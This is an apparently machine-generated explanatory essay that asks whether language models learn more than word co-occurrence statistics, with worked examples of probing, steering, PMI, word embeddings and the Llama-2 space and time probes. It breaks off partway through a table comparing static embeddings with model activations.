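# What Language Models Learn of Human Concepts and Social Perspectives Beyond Word Co-occurrence

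## How language models are trained and how researchers look inside them

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. For example, "water", "milk", "tea" and "wine" could all grammatically follow "Every evening before I go to sleep I drink some", but how likely each one is depends on who is speaking. An adult may well say "wine", but a seven-year-old almost certainly won't. *Probabilistic adaptation of language comprehension for individual speakers* (Wu, Rao and Cai, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used this sentence in a slightly different order. Electrodes recorded people's brain responses as they heard a child's voice say it with the word "wine" in it.

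The unfinished sentence does not identify the writer, but the lines before it might, by mentioning homework or a mortgage. A model could use those lines to make a good prediction in more than one way. It might have learned from a vast amount of text that "milk" appears near "homework" more often than expected by chance. Or its internal state might carry something closer to an estimate that the writer is a child, which could also affect its predictions about spelling, jokes and what the writer would call unfair. The question is whether learning to predict text gives a model structured representations of human concepts, types of person, points of view and disputed ideas such as fairness, or only a record of which words appear together.

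### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Formally, a language model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it (Andreas, 2022, *Language Models as Agent Models*). To generate text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and predicts again.

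Training starts from a network whose parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, are random. The developers run it over real text and score its predictions with a loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

They then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeat this over trillions of tokens.

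The loss encourages a model to take account of who is speaking. Suppose children and adults write the bedtime sentence equally often in the training text. Children end it with "milk" 60% of the time and never with "wine", while adults end it with "wine" 60% of the time and never with "milk". A model that ignores the speaker does best by giving each word a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20 whenever either word appears. A model that tracks the speaker can give 0.6 to "milk" for children and to "wine" for adults, which lowers that loss to 0.51.

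Training therefore pushes the model to use whatever the context reveals about the writer. Andreas illustrates this with an odder text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would be likely to believe. But the loss has no term for speakers or beliefs. A model could lower it by forming an internal estimate of the speaker, or by using any set of word patterns that happened to separate children's texts from adults'.

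### Layers and activations

A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities through a few dozen layers of computation. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. This list resembles a static embedding, the fixed list of numbers that older systems computed for each word from word counts. Each layer then updates the list at every position, partly through a mechanism called attention, which draws on the lists at other positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

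The list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one position in the text is an activation. In the simplified notation of Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, the activation r after layer ℓ is the previous one plus two additions:

r_ℓ = r_ℓ₋₁ + (what attention brings in from other positions) + (what a small network computes at this position)

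After the last layer, L, the model multiplies r_L entry by entry with a stored list u_v for each candidate token v and sums the products. The probability of v is proportional to the exponential of that sum, exp(u_v · r_L).

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that each position in a text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and that the model's answer comes from the last position. For the word "homework" in the first line to raise the probability of "milk", it must influence the activation at "some" by the final layer. Researchers can trace this influence because they can record every activation, replace it and run the computation again. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. A single point in a brain scan typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

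### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train an assistant in two phases. Pretraining on text produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that its responses in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" better match what the developers want (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens aimed at code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. These three stages produced the base model. For the version that reasons before it answers, post-training also had three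 stages: imitating example responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks where a program can check the answer. For the largest model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

Because the question here is about pretraining, the base model is the natural thing to examine. An assistant's orderly representation of politeness, for instance, might be due in large part to post-training that favoured polite answers. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly refines one of the many characters a model learned to simulate in pretraining. If they are right, results from assistants largely apply to base models too. But their view is a hypothesis about the point in dispute, so it cannot replace a test on the base model.

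Some base models are trained on more than ordinary human writing. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. Results from such a model are evidence about what it learns from predicting text, but people prepared some of that text with assistants in mind.

### Reading outputs

The simplest method is to examine a model's output. Researchers can let the model write and judge the text, or directly compare the probabilities it assigns to different words. Laubrock, who studied whether models can tell human-written from AI-written German, used the difference log P("KI") − log P("Mensch"), the German words for "AI" and "human". He averaged it over both orders of the answer options, since the order alone can bias the result. His main comparisons excluded any condition in which a model gave the two words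 less than 30% of the total probability. For the bedtime sentence, the measure would be log P("milk") − log P("wine"), taken once after a page about homework and once after a page about a mortgage.

A difference between the two pages would show that the predictions depend on the context in the right way, but not how the model produces them. In a pair of texts from Andreas, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt calls Pat a physicist, the model's continuation has Pat predict that the two will fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the continuation has Pat expect the bowling ball to land first. Each prediction fits the person described, but the model could be using a general representation of expertise or drawing on many sentences in which physicists get physics right. The model was also a post-trained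 version of GPT-3.

Bad answers are also hard to interpret. The model may lack the information, or its activations may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. A base model may also continue the text without answering the question, because on many pages one question follows another.

### Probing

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, while the model itself stays as it is. They run the model over texts whose property they already know, save the activations, and fit a linear formula:

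ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w a list of weights of the same length, b a constant and ŷ the prediction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and four passages produced these:

| Written by | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Score −h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a child | (1, 2) | +1 |
| a child | (4, 5) | +1 |
| an adult | (2, 1) | −1 |
| an adult | (5, 4) | −1 |

Neither number separates the groups on its own, since both groups include low and high values of each. The weights w = (−1, 1) with b = 0 separate them perfectly. Plotted on a graph, these weights form an arrow pointing up and to the left, which researchers call a "direction" for the concept. A new passage with the activation (3, 5) scores 2, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−ŷ), converts to a probability of 0.88 that a child wrote it.

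Real activations have thousands of entries, and the property may be a number instead of a category. Kim and colleagues predicted a politician's position y between liberal and conservative from the activations h. They chose the weights w that minimise Σ(y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖², the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because, without it, a probe with 4,000 weights can nearly always fit 500 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. For the same reason, a probe should be judged only on texts that were not used to fit it.

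A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the main options. Researchers can train the same probe on a network with random parameters, or on static embeddings. They can also give the probe a control task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising, and subtract its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. The most important comparison for studying what models learn beyond word counts is with simple text features. If the children's passages contain "homework" and the adults' do not, a probe that detects only that word will appear to detect age. Laubrock therefore compared his probes with classifiers that used only short sequences of words or letters, and with a probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer.

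A probe that passes these checks shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a linear formula can extract. Belinkov stresses that this doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because the probe's training doesn't involve the model's own predictions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that predicting when a model will refuse a request from one layer's activations is enough to show that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

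### Steering

To find out whether a direction makes a difference, researchers add it to the activations and watch the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the operation as

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α the strength of the push. The usual recipe for v is to average the activations from two contrasting sets of texts and subtract. In the toy example the children's average is (2.5, 3.5) and the adults' (3.5, 2.5), so v = (−1, 1). This happens to be the probe's direction too, though in a real model the two need not coincide. Adding v once to the adult activation (5, 4) gives (4, 5), which is exactly what one of the children's passages produced. The remaining layers process the altered list in the ordinary way, and the researcher checks whether "milk" has gained on "wine".

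If the model uses the direction, changing it changes the model's behaviour. A careful experiment also rules out the possibility that any change of the same size would have had the same effect. Laubrock compared his direction with random ones of equal length, tried several strengths, and recorded how many of the altered activations stayed within the range that real texts produce. Activations far outside that range may make the model behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the concept.

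Steering cannot single out one direction as *the* representation of a concept. Suppose the later layers of the toy model respond only to h₂ − h₁. Then adding (0, 2), (−2, 0) or (−1, 1) has the same effect on the output, because each raises the difference by 2. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a general version. Pushing the activation a small amount α along v changes the output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. To this approximation, adding any v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v makes no difference to the output. This undercuts claims to have found the exact direction for honesty or age. It is a much smaller problem for the weaker claim that a model's predictions depend on information of that kind, especially where a probe and a steering experiment agree.

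Probing and steering both require researchers to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, and researchers can then look through the dictionary for directions that seem to match concepts. The dictionary gives a compact description of the activations, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the method does not establish that it is the only one.

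### "Only statistics" and "real understanding"

One common view is that language models contain only statistics. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie as saying that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". People often cite the phrase "stochastic parrot", from Emily Bender and colleagues, to make the same point. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) consider this a misreading. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they argue that the metaphor is about the missing link between text and the situations in which people use language, and does not rule out that models acquire internal structure.

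The phrase "only statistics" describes every language model, whatever happens inside it, because a model by definition computes a probability distribution over the next token, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), from regularities in text. This would be true even of a model that formed a precise internal estimate of the writer's age and used it across every topic. No experiment could therefore support or contradict the claim that a model is only statistics.

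The term "real understanding" has a different problem, which is that nobody has settled what it requires. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework that separates accounts based on ability from accounts based on internal models. A machine that performs well on tests understands by the first kind of account, but not by the second if its internal representations are inadequate. They defend the possibility that machines understand, arguing that a simple training objective can produce complex processing, just as evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction but has produced territorial defence and social bonds. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the training objective that a model can have no complex internal processing, but it leaves open what would count as evidence of understanding.

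The claim that a language model learns "only statistics" becomes testable when researchers specify which statistics they mean, such as counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other. They can then work out what information those counts provide and check whether the model's activations and predictions go further. To test the claim that a model has "understanding", researchers have to narrow it to a particular piece of information, such as the speaker's age, and show that the information is present in the model and that its predictions depend on it. Going further than the counts can mean several things, but every version of the test requires measuring how much information the counts already contain.

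## Word co-occurrence statistics and how much they contain

### Counting pairs of words

Researchers measure co-occurrence by sliding a window along a large body of text and counting every pair of words that falls inside it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues did this for English Wikipedia in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They kept only the 25,000 most frequent words, which left 2.72 billion words of running text, and counted every pair of words within 16 places of each other, giving closer pairs more weight.

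Dividing the count for one pair by the total for all pairs gives the pair probability P_ij, the share of all co-occurrences that involve word i and word j. Adding up P_ij over every possible partner j gives the word probability P_i. If someone shuffled the text, i and j would still meet now and then, with a probability of about P_i P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the real figure with that one:

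PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

Suppose "homework" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "milk" 1 in 5,000. By chance, they would make up 1 in 50 million pairs. If they actually make up 1 in 25 million, they occur together twice as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 2, or 0.69. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often. Without the division by P_i P_j, "the" would have the highest score with almost every word.

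The idea that such patterns reflect meaning comes from linguistics in the 1950s. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* credits it to Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957), whose version people still quote: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". According to this "distributional hypothesis", two words are similar in meaning to the extent that they appear in similar contexts. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) explain that if "doctor" and "lawyer" both often appear near "work" and "job", a method based on shared contexts will treat them as similar even if no text mentions them side by side.

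### From counts to word vectors

The full co-occurrence table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries. A static embedding compresses it into one vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, for each word. The best-known method, word2vec (2013), trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the vector that the network learns for each word. The related method GloVe fits its vectors to co-occurrence counts, and fastText uses parts of words, such as prefixes and suffixes, as well as whole words.

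Word2vec never builds the table of counts, but it ends up with nearly the same vectors as a direct calculation from the table would give. The relevant table is a slightly modified version of PMI:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M_ij is close to PMI when two words appear together about as often as chance predicts, but it always stays between −2 and 2. For "homework" and "milk", it is 0.67. As Karkada and colleagues explain, training word2vec is approximately the same as finding word vectors whose dot products, w_i · w_j, are as close as possible to M_ij.

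The best solution uses the eigenvectors of the table. An eigenvector is a pattern that assigns a number to every word, with a special property: multiplying the table by the pattern returns the same pattern, scaled by a constant. The constant is its eigenvalue, λ. The whole table is a sum of such patterns, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each weighted by its eigenvalue:

M_ij = λ₁ φ₁(i) φ₁(j) + λ₂ φ₂(i) φ₂(j) + …

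Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the table. An embedding with 300 numbers per word in effect keeps only the 300 strongest patterns. For each of these patterns, it stores √λ · φ(i) for word i.

### The four seasons

A table of four words is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the names of the seasons had these associations:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
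| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

In these made-up numbers, each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of its neighbours and 0.1 with its opposite.

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts spring with autumn. Multiplying it by the row for spring gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the row for autumn gives 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The rows for summer and winter both give 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.9, so the pattern is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.9. The pattern that contrasts summer with winter, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

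Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the vectors:

| | λ = 1.9 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Summer | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Winter | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first column is the same for every season, so it doesn't tell them apart. Read as map coordinates, the two middle columns put spring in the east, summer in the north, autumn in the west and winter in the south, all 0.67 from the centre. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order, although nobody built a circle or the repeating year into the calculation. An embedding with three numbers per word would lose the last column and keep the circle.

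The circle depends on neighbouring seasons being more strongly associated than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons had an association of 0.4, the eigenvalues would be 2.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Each season would then be equally far from all the others, and the vectors would contain no information about the order of the seasons.

### Circles, timelines and maps

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their main assumption is that the association between two words depends only on how far apart the words are on some scale, such as the calendar. April and June, for example, should have the same association as September and November. This holds well for months in the Wikipedia counts, where the association falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

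If the words are evenly spaced on a scale that repeats, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. When association falls off with distance along the scale, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine gives a circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. Places need two dimensions, and their strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. A linear formula can therefore easily recover a year or a location from the vectors, as probes have also done from the activations of language models.

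The predicted shapes appear in word vectors computed from Wikipedia. They also appear in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a base model from Google, when it reads prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months form a circle, the years from 1700 to 2020 form a curve, and the 48 contiguous US states show the slow variation the theory predicts.

The fit isn't perfect. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia articles cover those years so heavily that they no longer follow the pattern of other years. In Gemma, years that end in the same digits have similar activations, because the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. The strongest pattern among US states in Gemma separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, so the researchers left that pattern out of the comparison.

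These results show that counts of word pairs are enough to produce the circle, the timeline and the map. Finding a circle of months inside a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has learned more than co-occurrence. Gemma may still use more than these counts.

### Why the circle survives when the month counts are gone

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together, such as "from March to April". They overwrote the entry for every pair of months with zero, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts. Deleting the sentences themselves would also have removed some co-occurrences between months and other words. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table.

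The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors closely approximated the month-to-month associations that the researchers had erased.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year is a latent variable here, an unstated fact behind a text that makes many of its words easier to predict. In the researchers' model, each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is

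P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is a bump that is highest when t = t_i. Suppose that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year then gives every pair of seasonal words an association that depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The whole seasonal vocabulary follows the same rule as the months, so the table contains the same information many times over.

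The four seasons can show how this works. We add four words, "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski", one for each season. Each has an association of 1 with its own season, 0.4 with the neighbouring ones and 0.1 with the opposite one, and the new words have the same pattern of associations among themselves. We then set every association between two season names to zero, including each name's association with itself. In the resulting eight-word table, the two patterns that made the circle each have an eigenvalue of 1.46, still second only to the pattern that is the same for every season. The season names still lie on a circle in the right order, but its radius falls from 0.67 to 0.45.

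The erased entries matter even less when there are more seasonal words, because the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the months take up only 12 × 12 = 144 entries however large the vocabulary is. Karkada and colleagues also recovered the order of the months using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-to-month entries erased. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help, as expected, since they have no season.

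Karkada and colleagues point to a similar result for analogies. Word vectors are known for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that this arithmetic still works when the training text leaves out every sentence that contains a pair of words from the analogy.

The strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table reflect the time of year, even though the table has no entry for it. This makes it harder to test what a language model has learned. If the model's activations contain an unstated fact such as the season, the model may have inferred it from the text it was given, or the activations may reflect which words occur together across the training set.

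### Trees of "is-a" relations

Every daisy is a flower, and every flower is a plant. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, ask whether co-occurrence counts also contain this kind of hierarchy. They took the relations from WordNet, a database of English words, and measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them on the tree these relations form.

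On average, words that are closer on the tree are more strongly associated in Wikipedia. In the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted, association falls from 1.97 for a word with itself to 0.57 at one step and 0.17 at two. They prove that whenever association is positive and falls with distance on a regular tree, the eigenvectors split the tree from the top down. For example, suppose a tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. With the fitted curve, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for all seven words. The next, with an eigenvalue of about 2.7, has opposite signs for the plant branch and the animal branch. Two more, with eigenvalues of about 1.8, separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

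To test this more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. They compared the patterns the theory predicts with those in word2vec-style vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, also a base model. Unembeddings are the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled.

The match was much weaker in the middle-layer activations of Gemma and a small Llama model. An unembedding is one fixed list of numbers for each token, much like a static embedding, so it is where one would most expect a pattern from word counts. The prompts in this test were single words, so the test provides little evidence about how the models represent concepts in a full sentence.

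The result also bears on an earlier explanation of how language models represent hierarchy. Park and colleagues had found that in Gemma the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to the direction for "animal". They argued that this arrangement is useful because it would let a model switch from "bird" to "fish" without changing the "animal" part. Nava and Wyart computed vectors from their fitted curve alone and found nearly the same angles. The arrangement may still be useful, but its existence doesn't show that it arose for that reason.

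### Stereotypes and facts about society

Months and animals have an orderly structure that most writers agree on. Social associations are messier, but they are in the counts as well.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, based their study on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People tend to be faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people associate the concepts that share a category.

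The researchers replaced speed with the angle between word vectors. They used GloVe vectors computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, the score is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare flowers with insects, the researchers took the difference between the average scores of the two groups and divided it by the standard deviation across all the words. The result is called the effect size and can be at most 2.

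| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The two columns agree on the direction of each association, but the sizes of the associations aren't comparable because the figures for people come from response times and those for GloVe come from differences between words. The last row therefore doesn't show that web text is more than twice as biased as people are.

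The vectors also reflect facts. For 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how much closer each word was to words like "she" and "woman" than to words like "he" and "man". These scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. So a model could learn roughly what share of plumbers or nurses are women without reading any employment figures.

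Compressing co-occurrence statistics into embeddings seems to help. The researchers mention earlier pilot experiments on free word association in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results than embeddings do. A fair comparison for a language model is therefore a good static embedding, since raw counts would be too easy to beat.

### Social class, size and danger

A word's position between two opposites can be more informative than its overall similarity to other words. Kozlowski and colleagues measured this position along what are often called semantic axes. To build the axis for social class, they subtracted the vector for "poor" from that for "rich", did the same with pairs such as "affluence" and "poverty", and averaged the differences. The cosine between this axis and the vector for "opera" measures how strongly the word is associated with the upper class in the text.

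In one survey, 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, including foods, sports, music genres and first names, on gender, class and race scales from 0 to 100. Across four embeddings, the correlation between these ratings and the words' positions was 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class and 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The lowest correlation for race came from an embedding based on scanned books, which include many technical works.

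The figures for class may be lower because the counts contain less information about it, or because "rich" and "poor" capture class less well than "man" and "woman" capture gender. The respondents also disagreed more about class than about gender, which could have lowered the figures.

Music historians trace techno partly to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but its position in the embedding was towards the "white" end of the race axis, and the people surveyed placed it there too. The counts contain the common association, even where it differs from the history.

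Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used the same kind of axis for more everyday properties. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous, and a single measure of similarity between their vectors can't express both facts. An axis from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge" represents size, and one from "safe" to "dangerous" represents danger.

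The researchers ran 52 tests, each pairing a category with a property, such as animals with size or cities with cost. They compared the order of the words along the axis in GloVe with ratings from 25 people per test. The median correlation was 0.47, and the correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The match was statistically significant in 32 tests.

The successes extend beyond easy extremes like whales and mice. In those 32 tests, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, but it also made the ratings less consistent. People's ratings were highly consistent in most tests, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the failures. Some knowledge that people share about the world is hard to recover from the counts, at least with a straight line between two opposites.

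Both ends of the axis matter. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. An animal's size therefore shows up in the contrast between "big" and "small", not simply in how close its vector is to "big", and a researcher has to know to look for that contrast.

### What a static embedding cannot do

A static embedding gives each word a single vector, whatever the word means in a given sentence. In the Wikipedia vectors of Karkada and colleagues, "May" was out of place on the circle of months because the same vector also represented the verb "may". Gemma shows the same distortion when given the month names on their own. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, and May moves to its place on the circle. Unlike a static vector, Gemma's activation for "May" changes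 with the surrounding words.

Co-occurrence counts also ignore word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three pairs of words at the same distances, so they add the same amounts to the table. The table can show that dogs, men and biting go together, but not who bit whom. The same applies to sentences about who believes, owes or promises something.

Finally, a static embedding does not represent who wrote what. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare their method to measuring the average association among everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how those people differ. Researchers can get around this by sorting the texts first. Kozlowski and colleagues computed separate vectors for each decade of the twentieth century, and others have trained word2vec separately on the texts of opposing political camps. But in each case the researchers decided which texts belonged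 together, and a single set of vectors cannot switch between groups' associations.

In the bedtime sentence, therefore, the vectors for "drink", "milk" and "wine" are the same whether the writer is a child or an adult. A program could still use them to make a better guess by adding up the association between "milk" and every word on the page, doing the same for "wine", and choosing the higher total. After a page about homework, it might well choose "milk". But a mother writing about helping her daughter with homework uses many of the same words as the daughter would, so the program might choose "milk" for her too.

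## What it would mean to go beyond co-occurrence, and how to test it

A language model can favour "milk" over "wine" after a page about homework, but so can a program that only adds up word associations. To test whether the model has learned more than such a program, researchers must first define "beyond co-occurrence". The phrase can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

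### Four meanings of "beyond"

A language model may use word order and long stretches of context as well as counts of word pairs. The usual way to represent a sentence with static embeddings is to average the vectors of its words. Suppose "the" has the vector (0, 1), "dog" (4, 1), "bit" (2, 5) and "man" (−1, 2). Then "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both average to (1, 2), so no probe, however complex, can recover who was bitten from that average. A language model can give the two sentences different activations. This is a fairly weak test, though, because a table of counts for five-word sequences would also separate the sentences without estimating anything about dogs or men.

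A model may infer a latent variable, such as whether the writer is a child. This inference can combine clues that have no words in common, like a spelling mistake and a mention of a bunk bed. One clue can also outweigh another. For example, "homework" suggests that the writer is a child, but much less strongly if the writer also mentions "my daughter".

A model may use the variable to produce its output, but showing this requires separate evidence, because a probe could read the writer's age from the activations at one layer even if no later layer used that information.

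Finally, a model may have a connection to things outside text. People learn the word "dog" partly by seeing and touching dogs, while a model trained on text has only what people wrote about them. Such a model could still track who bit whom, infer the writer's age and use both in its predictions. A camera that prints "dog" whenever its sensor detects one has a connection to dogs but does none of these things.

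This list does not include going beyond statistics in general, because everything a model learns from text is a function of that text, whether it is a table of pair counts or a detailed simulation of the writer. A test needs a smaller class of functions for the model to go beyond, such as averages of static embeddings.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They concluded that their evidence favoured the latter.

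They gave base models from the Llama-2 family nothing but names, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Linear probes then predicted the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places and the year of death of 37,539 historical figures. The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than always guessing the average scores 0. On names left out of the probes' training data, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. On a separate set of places in New York City, many of them obscure, it reached only 0.36.

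A probe can get a high R² on a world map without distinguishing places within a country. Suppose there are four towns, two in a northern country at latitudes 60 and 64, and two in a southern country at 38 and 42. Predicting the average, 51, for every town gives squared errors that total 500. A probe that predicts latitude from the country alone would give 62 for the northern towns and 40 for the southern ones, with a squared error of 4 for each town, or 16 in all. Its R² is 1 − 16/500 ≈ 0.97, even though it predicts the same latitude for both towns in each country.

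Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that if the activations contain a label for each country, the probe can learn each label's coordinates from its training data. The map would then be in the probe, and the model would contain only a list of countries. They therefore trained probes without any places from one country, tested them on that country, and repeated this for the others. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because labels for larger regions could produce the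 same pattern.

They also looked for signs that the model uses the information. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found single neurons whose response follows the date or location of the text's subject. They gave the model a prompt saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19" and set one "time neuron" to a series of values, which changed the predicted decade. When they set one "space neuron" to zero, the model's predictions got worse most in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe".

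### The same probes on static embeddings

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated four published decoding analyses with static embeddings in place of activations. The analyses of place and time came from Gurnee and Tegmark, and those of pain and emotion from two studies published in 2026. The probes were of the same kind as in the original studies, and the names and training-test split were also the same for places and historical figures. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" is halfway between those for "Caspian" and "sea".

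Averages are at a disadvantage with names, because "Paris" has the same vector in Paris, Texas, as in Paris, France. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. For comparison, Barenholtz also ran the probes on two base models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, and came within 0.01 of the published R² for Llama-2-7B. The table shows the results for test items that have a Wikipedia vector.

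| | Places: R² for latitude / longitude | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
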